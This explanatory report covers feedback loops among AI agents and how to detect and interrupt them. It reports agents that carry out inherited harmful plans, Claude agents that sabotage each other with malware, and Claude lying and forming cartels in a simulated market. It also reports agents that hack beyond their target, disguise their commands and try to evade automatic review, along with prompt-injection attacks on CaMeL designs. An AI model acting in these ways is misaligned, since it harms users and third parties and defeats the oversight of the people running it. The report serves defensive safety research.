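The rise from 0–5 per cent to 40–95 per cent overstates the effect of inheriting a plan. On average, the models did harm about 1 per cent of the time on ordinary tasks, 40 per cent after a direct request and 69 per cent with an inherited plan. More than half of the increase therefore comes from giving the model a harmful goal, whoever gives it. Inheriting the plan adds another 29 points on average, but the effect varies between models. Nine of DeepSeek's 20 scenarios changed from safe to harmful and none changed back, while Qwen's total of harmful scenarios rose by one, which could easily be chance.

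A ready-to-run action seems to matter more than the reasoning before it. When Wu and colleagues cut the records short, DeepSeek never did harm, though it mostly stalled or ran out of time instead of choosing the safe action. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in six of 60 shortened runs, all among the 22 in which the record ended with a complete tool call. This part of the study was exploratory, and the cuts changed both the record's length and the kind of text at its end.

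Each model attempted each version of a scenario only once. A model that does no harm in 20 ordinary tasks could still have a true rate of harm as high as about 14 per cent, so the results don't show that agents rarely think of unsafe plans themselves. The inherited plans were also artificial and harmful from the start. Since a single tool call was enough to do the harm, the test measured the agents' disposition to do harm rather than a new capability.

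The researchers also did not test whether an agent that accepted a plan would pass it on, as it would have to for the plan to spread. Anderson cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who studied the spread of misaligned ideas between agents and found the risk easy to mitigate at present. He suggests that they may have found this partly because realistic spread is hard to simulate.

### Conflict and coordination among Claude agents

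Anderson also describes experiments by Anthropic in which the parts were closer to harmless. In one, several Claude agents worked on the same code with slightly different goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. They often tried to stop one another, and some used increasingly aggressive malware that could copy itself.

Converting a program to another language is ordinary work, and the trouble began only when agents with incompatible instructions shared the code. Each agent's countermeasures gave the others a reason to respond, which probably created a feedback loop. But the experimenters had designed the goals to conflict, and nothing suggests that the agents learned to write malware during the experiment.

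In another case, Anthropic trained Claude to resist exploitation by other agents, and in a simulated market Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared in Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without either. This comparison is better evidence about the effects of training than anything from the Hugging Face incident, but the behaviour occurred in a simulation and didn't involve a feedback loop.

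In Anthropic's search for software flaws, a swarm did about as well as independent agents, which is evidence against a large benefit from coordination. Each independent agent had its own section of the code, so it could find any flaw confined to that section without help.

Anderson expects real attacks to gain more, and not only from speed. One agent can tell another what to look for, which may help the group combine several flaws into one attack. A calculation with invented figures shows how he and Anthropic could both be right. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1 per cent chance of making a particular discovery. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent, whether or not they share results. Suppose instead that an attack needs two such discoveries. If the agents work alone, one agent has to make both, and the chance that any of them does is about 0.1 per cent. If they share everything,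 different agents can make the two discoveries, and the chance rises to about 40 per cent.

The advantage would be smaller in practice if one agent could try many times, or if agents running on the same model tended to miss the same things. The Hugging Face attack combined several discoveries, including the credentials, the weaknesses in the servers and the outside computer. But nobody has measured how likely a single agent was to make them all.

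### The chain that no case completes

None of these cases includes every step from harmless parts, through a growing loop and retraining, to a new harmful capability. The Hugging Face incident includes the most steps, but its main component could already hack, and the retraining happened before the attack. Anthropic's agents with conflicting goals started with harmless tasks, but the experiment involved no retraining. In RogueHandoff-20, the harm was present from the beginning.

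The links might already be connected in a system that nobody has examined closely. OpenAI's agents used improvised boards for two months before the attack, and the company discovered the reinforcement in training only when it went back through old records. A company whose agents had caused no public damage would have had less reason to check.

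## How can such a loop be detected before it does harm?

A company can start by mapping its own system before any damage occurs. The map will show where to measure a loop's strength, but not how strong it is.

### Mapping the connections

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for drawing such a map and searching it for hazards. It treats safety as a control problem, as Leveson does, and engineers already use it in aviation, rail and defence. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages.

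1. The analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards behind them. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are at their worst.
2. They draw who or what gives commands, what each command acts on and what information comes back.
3. For each command, they ask whether it could cause a hazard if nobody gives it, if someone gives it in the wrong situation, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long or too short a time.
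4. They work out how each of these unsafe commands could come about.

The questions don't assume that any part is broken, so the method can find harm from parts that work as designed. For the maintenance agent, the loss might be that customers receive code no human has approved. The table applies the third stage to two commands: the agent saves tools, and the company's engineers delete them.

| What goes wrong | Saving a tool | Deleting a tool |
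|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | A tool that confirms human approval never enters the library | The trial-mode tool stays because nobody knows the agent uses it |
| The command does harm | The agent saves the trial-mode tool because its test passed | The engineers remove the tool that confirms approval |
| The timing is wrong | The agent saves a tool before anyone has reviewed it | The engineers act after fine-tuning has taught the model the shortcut |
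| The duration is wrong | A tool meant for one test remains available for every job | The deletion lasts only until the agent writes the tool again |

The fourth stage then leads to the fast loop through the tool library, which rewards runs that skip approval. The engineers never learn about the skipped approvals, so they have no prompt to step in. The late deletion in the table also points to the slow loop through fine-tuning.

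Mylius argues that a fast-moving company can use STPA by starting with its worst potential losses, in reply to the common objection that the method takes too much work. He cites a Google pilot on the reliability of its services, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate was made in hindsight and concerns ordinary software, but the pilot took modest effort.

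*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a system much like the maintenance agent. The system, reconstructed from public documents, is a typical AI company in which an agent writes code and people review it. One of the methods, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how small, acceptable variations in everyday work can add up.

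FRAM revealed a loop through the company's code. The agent writes code, a developer submits it, reviewers accept it, and the agent reads that code as background for its next task. Over months, the tests and documentation also come to reflect the agent's judgement. If the agent has a systematic bias, the bias enters the tests that should catch it.

The maintenance agent could have the same loop, even though none of its six listed connections runs from its scripts to the test suite. The list is complete only if the tests stay fixed. If the agent is also allowed to repair faulty tests, the map needs a seventh connection, and the test suite is no longer an independent check.

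Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they can't say whether the loop occurs in any real company. They also note that other analysts could draw a different map from the same documents. FRAM assumes that everyone is trying to do their job, so it is better suited to accidental loops than to an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

The researchers used language models to suggest some of the hazards, which may have influenced what they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools for hazard analysis and finds hazards in the tools. For example, someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of a system.

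### Checking the map by machine

A program can check every path through a small map. Doshi, Hong and colleagues did this in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) for a calendar agent that could list events, change them and send email. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The calendar and email tools both work correctly, but the agent mentions the treatment when it moves the meeting and emails colleagues.

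The researchers used Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic, to write a simplified model of the agent's tools. They labelled which data was private and which tools could send data out. Alloy's analyser then tried every sequence of steps up to a fixed length and quickly found leaks. After the researchers added rules against such leaks, the analyser found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings.

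These results are preliminary, and they concern the model of the tools rather than the tools themselves. If someone labels private data as public, the check will miss the leak. It can also miss a harmful sequence longer than the limit, so a loop that needs 50 rounds to do damage could pass a ten-step check.

Auditing by closure has no such limit, because it works out everything a set of capabilities can eventually reach, provided someone has written down the rules. The maintenance agent's owners could run the audit each time the agent saves a tool, and the library would fail it as soon as it held the password, approval and copying tools.

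*Safety is Non-Compositional* adds two things that help with repeated audits. If a new rule needs an input the system can't yet reach, the closure stays the same, and the program only has to store the rule. The program can also list the rules that produced each ability in the closure, which shows a reviewer how the tools combine.

A closure can't show a loop directly, because producing a capability the system already has adds nothing to the closure. To find loops, the owners have to follow the arrows on the map until they return to their starting point. The repeated audits would lead them to the loop that runs through the tool library, since the library supplied the last tool, but they still wouldn't know how fast the library's contents spread.

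### Seeding a marked error

A developer can measure how far an error spreads by planting a harmless one with a recognisable mark and counting its copies. Xie and colleagues did this in six agent systems, using a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source. At each step they recorded which agents relied on the notice, excluding those that mentioned it only to reject it. By the end, every agent had adopted it in five of the six systems, including systems with a dedicated reviewer.

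An error planted in a manager spreads much further than one planted in a worker, and the error's wording also matters. In one system, when an attacker stated a false claim plainly, it reached the final result in at most 3.3 per cent of tasks. When the attacker presented it as company policy or as something an administrator had verified, it reached the final result in 85 to 97 per cent. A developer who plants one plainly worded error in one place could therefore greatly underestimate how far the loop can spread errors.

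With enough seeds, the developer can estimate the matrix of influences. Suppose the maintenance agent's owners plant 100 marked notes in one copy of the system and 100 marked tools in another. After one round, they count the new items in each copy that carry the mark. The counts here are invented.

| Planted | New marked notes | New marked tools |
|---|---|---|
| 100 notes | 70 | 40 |
| 100 tools | 60 | 50 |

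Each note leads to 0.7 new notes and 0.4 new tools, and each tool leads to 0.6 new notes and 0.5 new tools. The spectral radius λ is the larger solution of

(λ − 0.7)(λ − 0.5) = 0.4 × 0.6,

which is 1.1. The marked material therefore grows by 10 per cent a round, even though notes alone or tools alone would die out.

However, 100 seeds of each kind are too few to be sure of this. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, as counts of independent random events do, the 95 per cent interval for the spectral radius runs from about 0.95 to 1.25, so the loop might be shrinking. With 1,000 seeds of each kind and the same proportions, the interval would be about 1.05 to 1.15.

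The owners can then cut one connection in a copy of the system and compare it with the original. Suppose they stop the agent from writing notes about runs that used saved tools, so tools no longer influence notes. The expected numbers of new marked items, starting from 100 marked notes, are as follows.

| Round | All connections | Without the influence of tools on notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
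| 2 | 121 | 97 |
| 3 | 133 | 78 |
| 5 | 161 | 44 |

The two versions look the same after one round, because the planted notes first have to produce tools. Comparing them only then would wrongly suggest that the connection doesn't matter.

Seeding can also measure the wrong thing, because a false notice doesn't help an agent finish its work, whereas the trial-mode tool does. To measure how much usefulness helps something spread, the owners should also plant something harmless but useful, such as a command option that makes a test slightly faster. Xie and colleagues add that classifying each agent as convinced or unconvinced can miss one that absorbs only part of a false claim. A seed also can't show which new combinations the agent will invent, because it tracks something that already exists.

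### Repeating tests as the system changes

A self-evolving agent may change within a week of being tested, so its owners need to repeat the same safety and capability tests after every change to its memory, tools or weights. The timing of the tests also matters. In the customer-service simulation by Shao and colleagues, the agent suddenly got worse at about round 60, so a final test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

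Running every test each time the maintenance agent saves a tool could become expensive, so its owners might run a short set each time and the full set before each new model takes over. They should also keep a copy of every version. If a test fails, they can put old parts back to see which change caused the failure.

Suppose testers run 200 tests on each of four versions and count the unsafe actions. The old model produces 2 with the old notes and 6 with the new notes. The new model produces 5 with the old notes. If the two effects added up, the new model with the new notes would produce about 9. If it produces 40, the danger comes mainly from the combination, and testing the model and the notes separately would have missed most of it.

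The safeguards need testing as well. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a new model can arrive overnight while the monitors remain tuned to the old one. They also expect controls to weaken together, because the same pressures act on all of them. Staff grant exceptions, remove alarms that never seem to catch anything, and have more code to review in the same hours.

Tests should also cover the people around the software, as Weidinger and colleagues propose. For the maintenance agent, these include the reviewers. Carlucci and colleagues expect that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code will look for confirmation of the explanation, even without time pressure. The company could test this by submitting faulty changes with convincing explanations and counting how many the reviewers approve.

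Developers have begun to publish performance results for groups of agents. Anthropic reports its test results for Claude Opus 4.6 in a document called a system card. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, a multi-agent system scored 86.57 per cent and the best single agent scored 83.73 per cent. These scores measure what the combined system can do, but they don't show whether it becomes less cautious.

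OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a safety test prompted by the Hugging Face attack. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in products, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The test covers the situation that started the incident, but a good result for one model doesn't show what hundreds of copies would do with a shared message board.

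OpenAI also tested Astra on more than 54,000 simulated internal programming tasks, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a summary by the analyst firm Futurum Group. Astra never tried to get round the automatic review of its actions, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried 5 per cent of the time. Such a simulation comes closer to testing the assembled system because it includes the review as well as the model.

The tests themselves also change. Anthropic slightly lowered both BrowseComp scores after a better detector found more answers that agents had reached in unintended ways. In the change log of Astra's system card, OpenAI (2026) reports corrected health scores, updated alignment tests, and Astra's new results on those tests. Because a change in a test can look like a change in the system, a developer who wants to detect gradual change has to run the old and new versions of the test side by side for a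 while.

According to the same log, OpenAI added an appendix on 29 September about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A new product can therefore put a tested model into a system that didn't exist when the tests began.

### Tracing where material came from

Provenance records would let a developer recognise a model's output when it returns as data, memory or a tool. One method is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model favours one of the halves. Anyone with the key can check for the pattern by counting how many words come from the favoured half.

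In a text of 200 words, about 100 would come from the favoured half by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the model chose 140, the excess is more than five standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be chance. But if another model rewrites the text and only 110 (55 per cent) remain, the count looks ordinary. In a text of 2,000 words, 55 per cent would still be about 4.5 standard deviations above chance.

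A watermark works better for recognising a large collection of documents than a two-line note in an agent's memory. It also works poorly on code, because commands must be spelled exactly, which leaves the model few words to choose from. The developer needs the right key for every model whose text might return, and cannot detect text from models without a watermark this way.

A company can instead keep a direct record within its own system. Xie and colleagues built a lineage graph that splits each message into single claims and records where each claim came from and which other claims it supports or contradicts. An auditor can also build the graph from old message logs, then trace an error back to the agent that introduced it. A language model compares the claims' meanings, so the method can recognise a reworded claim, but the comparison can be wrong.

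Tools are harder to trace than claims because the maintenance agent reads many notes before it writes a script, and nobody can say exactly which of them shaped the result. If the record lists every note the agent read as a parent, almost every item will soon be listed as a descendant of almost every other. Listing only the notes the agent cites avoids this, but it relies on the agent's own account of what it used.

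The record may also be incomplete or false. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists unlogged calls to a model, and outputs attributed to different model versions without notice. In the Hugging Face incident, a record based on the agents' shared login would have shown the same account for all of them. Some agents also disguised the commands in their own records. A provenance record is therefore more trustworthy if a separate program writes it and the agent can't change it.

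Doshi and colleagues want every tool labeled with what it can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A company can check the labels on its own tools, but labels from outside suppliers may be false, which raises a similar problem. The researchers suggest accepting tools only from trusted suppliers or requiring certified labels.

Records can show which runs were used to fine-tune a model, but the model's weights don't show which run taught it a particular habit. To test whether certain runs are responsible, the owners can train a second model without them and compare the two. But they have to suspect the right runs first, and experiments on subliminal learning suggest that harmless-looking data can also carry a trait.

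### Too many combinations and too many owners

All these methods become harder as the system grows. With 40 tools, testing every group of three 300 times would take almost three million runs, and saving one more tool would add 780 groups. Analysts can use a map to direct the tests towards sensitive tools, but only if they have recognised which tools are sensitive.

The information needed to detect a loop is often spread across several organisations. The firm that trained the maintenance agent's model may not know about the tool library, and the company that owns the library can't inspect the model's training data. Each could map its own part accurately and still miss a loop that runs through both.

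Carlucci and colleagues compared the safety plans that AI developers publish and found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. For example, the plans named someone who could expand a deployment but nobody who could pause or restrict one or keep the access rules up to date. The companies may have people in these roles, but outsiders can't tell.

The researchers recommend that developers regularly report figures such as the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, the age of exceptions to access rules, and the time between an alarm and a response. Because the details could help an attacker, developers would give the full data only to a designated auditor and publish summaries. These figures could show that correction is weakening before an incident makes it obvious, although they don't measure a loop's gain.

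### What 300 clean runs can show

Even a good test can miss a rare failure. If a system has a true failure rate p and each run is independent, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate, roughly 3/n. After 300 runs with no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent.

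At that rate, the company would have 1,000 failures a day if it ran the system 100,000 times a day. To rule out more than about one a day with the same confidence, it would need about 300,000 clean runs. If all 54,000 tasks in OpenAI's simulation were independent chances to get round the review, a count of zero would be consistent with a rate of up to about one in 18,000. The limit would be higher if only some of the tasks offered such a chance.

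Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the 300 runs start from ten saved states of the agent's memory, 30 runs from each, and the danger depends on the state. The test has then sampled only ten states. Even if all ten are safe, up to 26 per cent of the states the agent might reach could be dangerous.

Tests can also miss a loop because the event that starts it is rare. Suppose a copy of the maintenance agent has a one in 2,000 chance each day of assembling a dangerous set of tools. Running 300 separate one-day tests would give only a 14 per cent chance of seeing it happen. If the company runs 5,000 copies, it should expect two or three cases on the first day. Because the copies share one memory, a single case could spread the idea to all of them.

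The owners can improve their chances of detecting a loop by testing its stages separately. Suppose an agent saves the password tool in 5 per cent of test periods, then the approval tool in 5 per cent of further periods once it has the first, and then the copying tool in 5 per cent once it has both. The whole sequence would occur once in 8,000 attempts. But if the owners start 300 tests from each stage, with the earlier tools already in the library, they should see about 15 successes at every stage. They can then multiply the three rates to estimate how often the whole sequence occurs. They can do this only for a sequence that someone has already identified.

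## How can a loop be interrupted, and at what cost?

Once the maintenance agent's owners have found a loop, they can cut a connection, weaken several, limit what the loop stores or stop the whole system. Each option takes time or sacrifices useful work. One of the strictest designs blocked every attack in a 2026 test, but its agents completed no tasks.

### Which connections to cut

Removing the maintenance agent's access to saved tools and notes and stopping its weekly fine-tuning together break every loop, so these two connections form a cut set. The agent would still repair faults, but it would have to solve familiar problems from scratch. The connection from fault reports to scripts is a cut set by itself, but cutting it switches the agent off.

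The owners can also leave the loops running and block the harm. Suppose another team runs the release server, which rejects any version that a person hasn't signed. Even if the agent learned every shortcut in the library, it couldn't send customers unread code.

Matsuoka's analysis of sabotage shows why such a gate is appealing. A hidden destructive rule can reach agents through an infected software release, shared memory or other agents, and a defender who tries to stop the spread may have to close all three routes. But the rule does damage only if the agent has the authority to destroy something, so removing that authority is a cut set with one member and prevents the damage whichever route the rule took.

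The gate works only if the agent can't change it. The approval service was also a gate, but the agent could start it in trial mode. Matsuoka describes a July 2025 attack in which someone slipped an instruction to delete files and cloud resources into an official update of Amazon's coding assistant, Q. The attack failed because of a syntax error, not because the assistant lacked permission to delete anything.

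Isolation cuts the connections between separate runs. Wu and colleagues found that switching off the network stopped data from passing between two test environments, while programs inside each one still ran. But an agent without a network can't install software, which is why OpenAI gave its agents a package store. A read-only store would have let agents install software without connecting their runs, provided it also hid what other agents had fetched.

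Isolation is often available but unused. Matsuoka cites tests by Zhang and colleagues in which a malicious message spread among OpenClaw agents by writing itself into their startup files. Disposable sandboxes stopped the full chain of infection in every test, whereas the most effective written warning only reduced the attack's success rate from 65 to 37 per cent. None of the 82 public configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined had the sandbox switched on.

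### Keeping untrusted text out of decisions

An agent that has to read outside material can still keep it from choosing what to do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a design for this purpose. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor, describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that specifies the tool calls.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address.
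3. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its origin and applies any security rules before each tool call.

A web page containing the text "email me the password" can affect what the second model extracts, but it can't add an email-sending step to the program.

This protection can fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. One agent fetched the data and another sent the message, and all three used CaMeL. The researchers had hidden in the database an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinator treated the database text as untrusted but put it into its request to the sending agent. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and wrote a program that sent both the Slack message and the email.

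Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If agents can pass results to one another freely, then in any hierarchy with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data steer an agent. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into instructions, which the receiving agent's planner reads, and data, which the planner can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

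Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without protection, 0.2 per cent of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past CaMeL in each agent had crossed from one agent to another, as in the Slack example. The test used 949 attack cases per model, but some of the attacks were weak, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection.

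Another approach is to limit where data may go. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labels every value with a list of permitted destinations. When a tool combines two values, the result keeps only the destinations that both lists allow. For example, if a confidential report may go only to internal email and a public template may go anywhere, a summary made from both may go only to internal email. A chain of tools can therefore remove permitted destinations but never add them. The method depends on correct labels and covers only data that passes through its checkpoint.

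These designs address only part of the maintenance agent's problem. They could stop a note from adding "start trial mode" to a plan, but a model that had learned the shortcut in fine-tuning might add that step even without the note.

### A shield against combinations

A shield can instead watch for dangerous combinations of capabilities. *Unsafe Only in Combination*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, considers an untrusted message, a private database and a tool that sends data out. Each may be useful alone, but together they let an attacker steal data. The researchers made matched versions of existing security tests with different capabilities present, to measure how much of the risk comes from the combination. For example, if attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time with any two of the three and 30 per cent with all three, most of the risk would come from the combination.

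The shield represents each dangerous combination as a rule with several inputs and a weight, much like the rules in the closure model. When a tool call would complete a combination, the shield looks for the least disruptive change that makes the call safe. For example, after the maintenance agent has used the password and the trial mode, the shield might block the copying tool for one job but leave all three tools in the library.

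Across three sets of tests, the shield reduced the attack success rate from 27.03 to 1.18 per cent. At the lower rate, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would succeed about 12 times. The shield let agents do more useful work than defences that track data flows, but that comparison doesn't measure how much less work an agent does with the shield than with no defence. The attacks began with a hostile message, so the tests don't show how well the shield would handle a combination that an agent assembled from its own harmless tools.

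### What strict designs cost

When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested agents on 112 professional tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Separating the instructions from the data lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so better planners seem to cope more easily with the restrictions.

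The drawbacks were much greater in tasks that nobody could plan in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks in which the agent had to react to what it found along the way, such as a checkout page that required it to log in first. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the usual test of such defences, require this. The table shows the results for GPT-4o in per cent.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
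|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 37.8 |
| Repeating the user's request after each step | 63.3 | 31.2 |
| PromptGuard2, a filter for planted instructions | 60.0 | 27.2 |
| PIGuard, a stricter filter | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| Progent, which updates tool permissions during the task | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| DRIFT, which makes a plan and checks departures from it | 30.0 | 0.8 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0 |

CaMeL also scored zero with the three other models in the main comparison. It has to write its program before the agent sees anything, so the program can't include a step that only a later page reveals. Li and colleagues used older models because newer ones had probably been trained on the standard attack. They concede that their attacks are weak against the latest models, so the loss of useful work is the more informative result. The maintenance agent would probably lose useful work too, since it often has to read an error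 message before it knows what to try next.

A planner can avoid the restriction by letting the data choose the steps, but this removes the protection. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), researchers asked a CaMeL agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could decide which tools ran. Switching on CaMeL's optional security rules blocked every attack but made the agents far less useful. The paper reports that another design, Randori, achieved near-perfect security without this loss.

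Some of the lost work may not be worth keeping, such as repairs that skip approval. *The Verifier Tax*, a study of airline and retail agents by Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, therefore counts safe successes separately from all successes.

A safeguard can even increase the useful work an agent does while under attack. *ToolSafe* (2026) describes a model that checks each tool call before it runs and gives the agent feedback. This cut harmful calls by 65 per cent on average and raised the completion of legitimate tasks by about 10 per cent. About a third of the harmful calls remained, which would be too many if a single call could cause a disaster. But if a check reduced a loop's gain by the same proportion, any loop with a gain below about 2.9 would die out.

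### Weakening a loop without cutting it

In Matsuoka's invented example with two classes of agent, each compromised networked agent compromises an average of 0.40 isolated agents. The problem stops growing if this average falls below 0.25 and the other influences stay the same. The table shows what happens to 100 compromised networked agents at different values of this average, ignoring any limit on the number of agents.

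| Isolated agents compromised per networked agent | Spectral radius | Long-run course | Total cases, including the first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.092 | Doubles every 8 generations | No limit |
| 0.24 | 0.993 | Halves every 100 generations | About 14,400 |
| 0.20 | 0.964 | Halves every 19 generations | About 2,700 |
| 0.10 | 0.878 | Halves every 5 generations | About 790 |
| 0 | 0.750 | Halves every 2 to 3 generations | 400 |

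Reducing the influence to 0.24 stops the growth but still allows more than 14,000 cases. Reducing it further to 0.20 prevents four fifths of them, so a company that can barely reach the threshold gets much more from a little extra effort. It can also combine smaller controls. For example, reducing both the rate of contact and the chance that a message works by 21 per cent lowers the influence from 0.40 to just below 0.25.

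A rate limit reduces the gain only if material loses its effect while it waits. If a note stays in memory until an agent reads it, the limit only slows the loop. At a gain of 1.05 per run, a shortcut doubles in 17 hours if the loop runs 20 times a day and in nearly three days if it runs five times a day. The delay gives people more time to notice the shortcut, but the agent also repairs fewer faults each day.

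People can interrupt a loop by writing some of the training data themselves. If the maintenance agent trains on 1,000 repairs a week, engineers would have to write at least 167 of them to meet the one-sixth threshold from the earlier example of a multiplying bias, and more for a safe margin.

An independent grader costs less, but its errors have to differ from the first grader's. Cheats took over in the earlier example because they always passed the tests, while correct answers passed 90 per cent of the time. Suppose a second grader accepts 95 per cent of the correct answers and has a 20 per cent chance of catching any cheat. Correct answers then pass both graders 85.5 per cent of the time and cheats 80 per cent, so the cheats decline.

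But suppose the second grader always catches one fifth of the methods of cheating and never catches the others. It still catches 20 per cent of cheats at first, but the advantage of the missed methods over correct answers rises from 11 to 17 per cent a round, because the second grader also rejects some correct answers. A grader that runs on the same model as the agent is especially likely to miss certain methods every time.

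Other agents can also correct errors. Wu and colleagues cite research in which groups resisted faulty agents better when members challenged one another's outputs or an inspector reviewed their messages. They also cite a study in which defences against the spread of malicious instructions made agents collaborate less well. An agent that distrusts other agents' messages may reject good advice as well as bad.

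### Limiting what a loop stores

Expiry dates limit how long a note or tool can influence others. If a note leads to 1.1 new notes, spread evenly over 60 days, deleting it after 50 days lowers the gain to about 0.92. But if an agent rewrites a 49-day-old note as a new one, the advice gets another 50 days. The copy should therefore keep the original's expiry date, which requires a record of where the copy came from.

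An expiry rule that deletes only tools the agent hasn't used recently will keep the trial-mode tool, because the agent uses it all the time. Deleting every old tool avoids this, but the agent then spends time rebuilding useful ones.

Owners can review changes before the agent keeps them. Matsuoka recommends storing facts separately from rules about how to act and preventing untrusted text from creating such rules. The agent could then save the fact that a trial mode exists, but a person would have to approve a note that recommends using it. He also recommends asking for permission again when the agent acts on an old memory, because a note that was harmless when written may have become dangerous since.

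If a person takes 15 minutes to review each tool, an agent that saves ten tools a day to its library takes up two and a half hours of a reviewer's day. A reviewer who looks at each tool alone will miss dangerous combinations, so the library also needs an automatic closure check of what the tools can do together.

Rollback means restoring an earlier version of the system. It fails if a copy of the unwanted material survives in any store that wasn't restored. Suppose the owners restore the tool library to last month's version, without the trial-mode tool. The shared memory still contains a note on how it worked, so the agent writes the tool again. If they restore the memory too, the fine-tuned model may still repeat the shortcut it learned in training. A backup or another copy of the agent may also put the note back when the stores next synchronise.

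Removing most of the copies only delays the problem. If a rollback deletes 99 per cent of them, a loop with a gain of 1.1 restores their number in about 48 trips. In the tests on OpenClaw agents that Matsuoka cites, the malicious text survived five restarts in all 90 trials because each restart loaded it from the startup file.

Matsuoka therefore recommends stopping the exchange of material before repairing anything. The owners first revoke the agents' credentials and turn off synchronisation, then rebuild each store from records of known origin, since an old backup may already contain the problem. After testing, they reconnect the agents gradually. The company loses any good tools and notes whose origin it can't establish, and it may have no working agent for days.

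### Stopping everything

Financial markets have more experience with emergency stops. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes as automatic trading programs reacted to one another, and then recovered most of the loss. During the fall, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in its main stock-index futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed.

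Regulators then introduced trading halts for individual shares and revised the existing halts for the whole market. Under current rules, a share normally stops trading for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. A 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 index stops the whole market for 15 minutes, unless the fall happens near the end of the day.

The evidence on these halts is mixed. Trading stopped across the whole US market four times in March 2020 and resumed each time, but on two of those days prices then fell considerably further. Nobody can know what would have happened without the halts. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 halts in individual shares and funds made it harder for traders to value many of the funds. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and abandoned it after four trading days, partly because investors seemed to rush to sell before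 trading stopped.

A market can correct itself during a trading halt, because people have time to check prices and new buyers have time to arrive. A stopped AI system doesn't correct itself in the same way, because its notes, tools and weights stay as they were. If the loop gain was 1.05 before the stop and nobody has changed anything, it will be the same when the system restarts.

OpenAI's interruptions in July 2026 show the difference between restarting a component and removing it. Replacing the shared package store erased the agents' messages, but the agents could still write to the new store, and a new message board appeared two days later. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI removed the main component by stopping training of the research model. But agents running on a different model had already reused the old keys, so the habit may have survived outside the research model.

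Markets also set the conditions for a halt in advance, so nobody has to argue for one while prices are falling. The maintenance agent's owners could do the same, for example by freezing the tool library whenever the number of notes recommending one shortcut doubles in a day. If ordinary variation triggered the rule on 1 per cent of days, they would have about four false alarms a year. Waiting three days for a meeting could be worse, because a loop that runs 20 times a day at a gain of 1.05 would make a shortcut about 19 times as common in that time.

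### When nobody owns the whole loop

A company can interrupt a loop that runs through other organisations by cutting connections at its own boundary. Hugging Face, for example, locked the agents out before OpenAI realised they were its own. In the two-class example, either side could stop the growth by reducing what it sends to the other. But the side that acts loses useful work, while both sides benefit, so each has a reason to wait for the other.

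Legal duties could change this, but the main rules apply to individual developers. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should consider possible risks from a model's access to tools and other AI systems, and from its tendency to collude or conflict with those systems. They should also test the model as they expect it to be used, including with similar tools and scaffolding. A developer could therefore have to examine a loop between its own model and a customer's tools, but the Code doesn't specifically require anyone to map a loop that runs through several firms.

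California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that sets out how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. In *Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The Act doesn't specifically require tests of how one company's agents interact with another's, and it usually won't cover a firm that only connects a bought model to its own tools.

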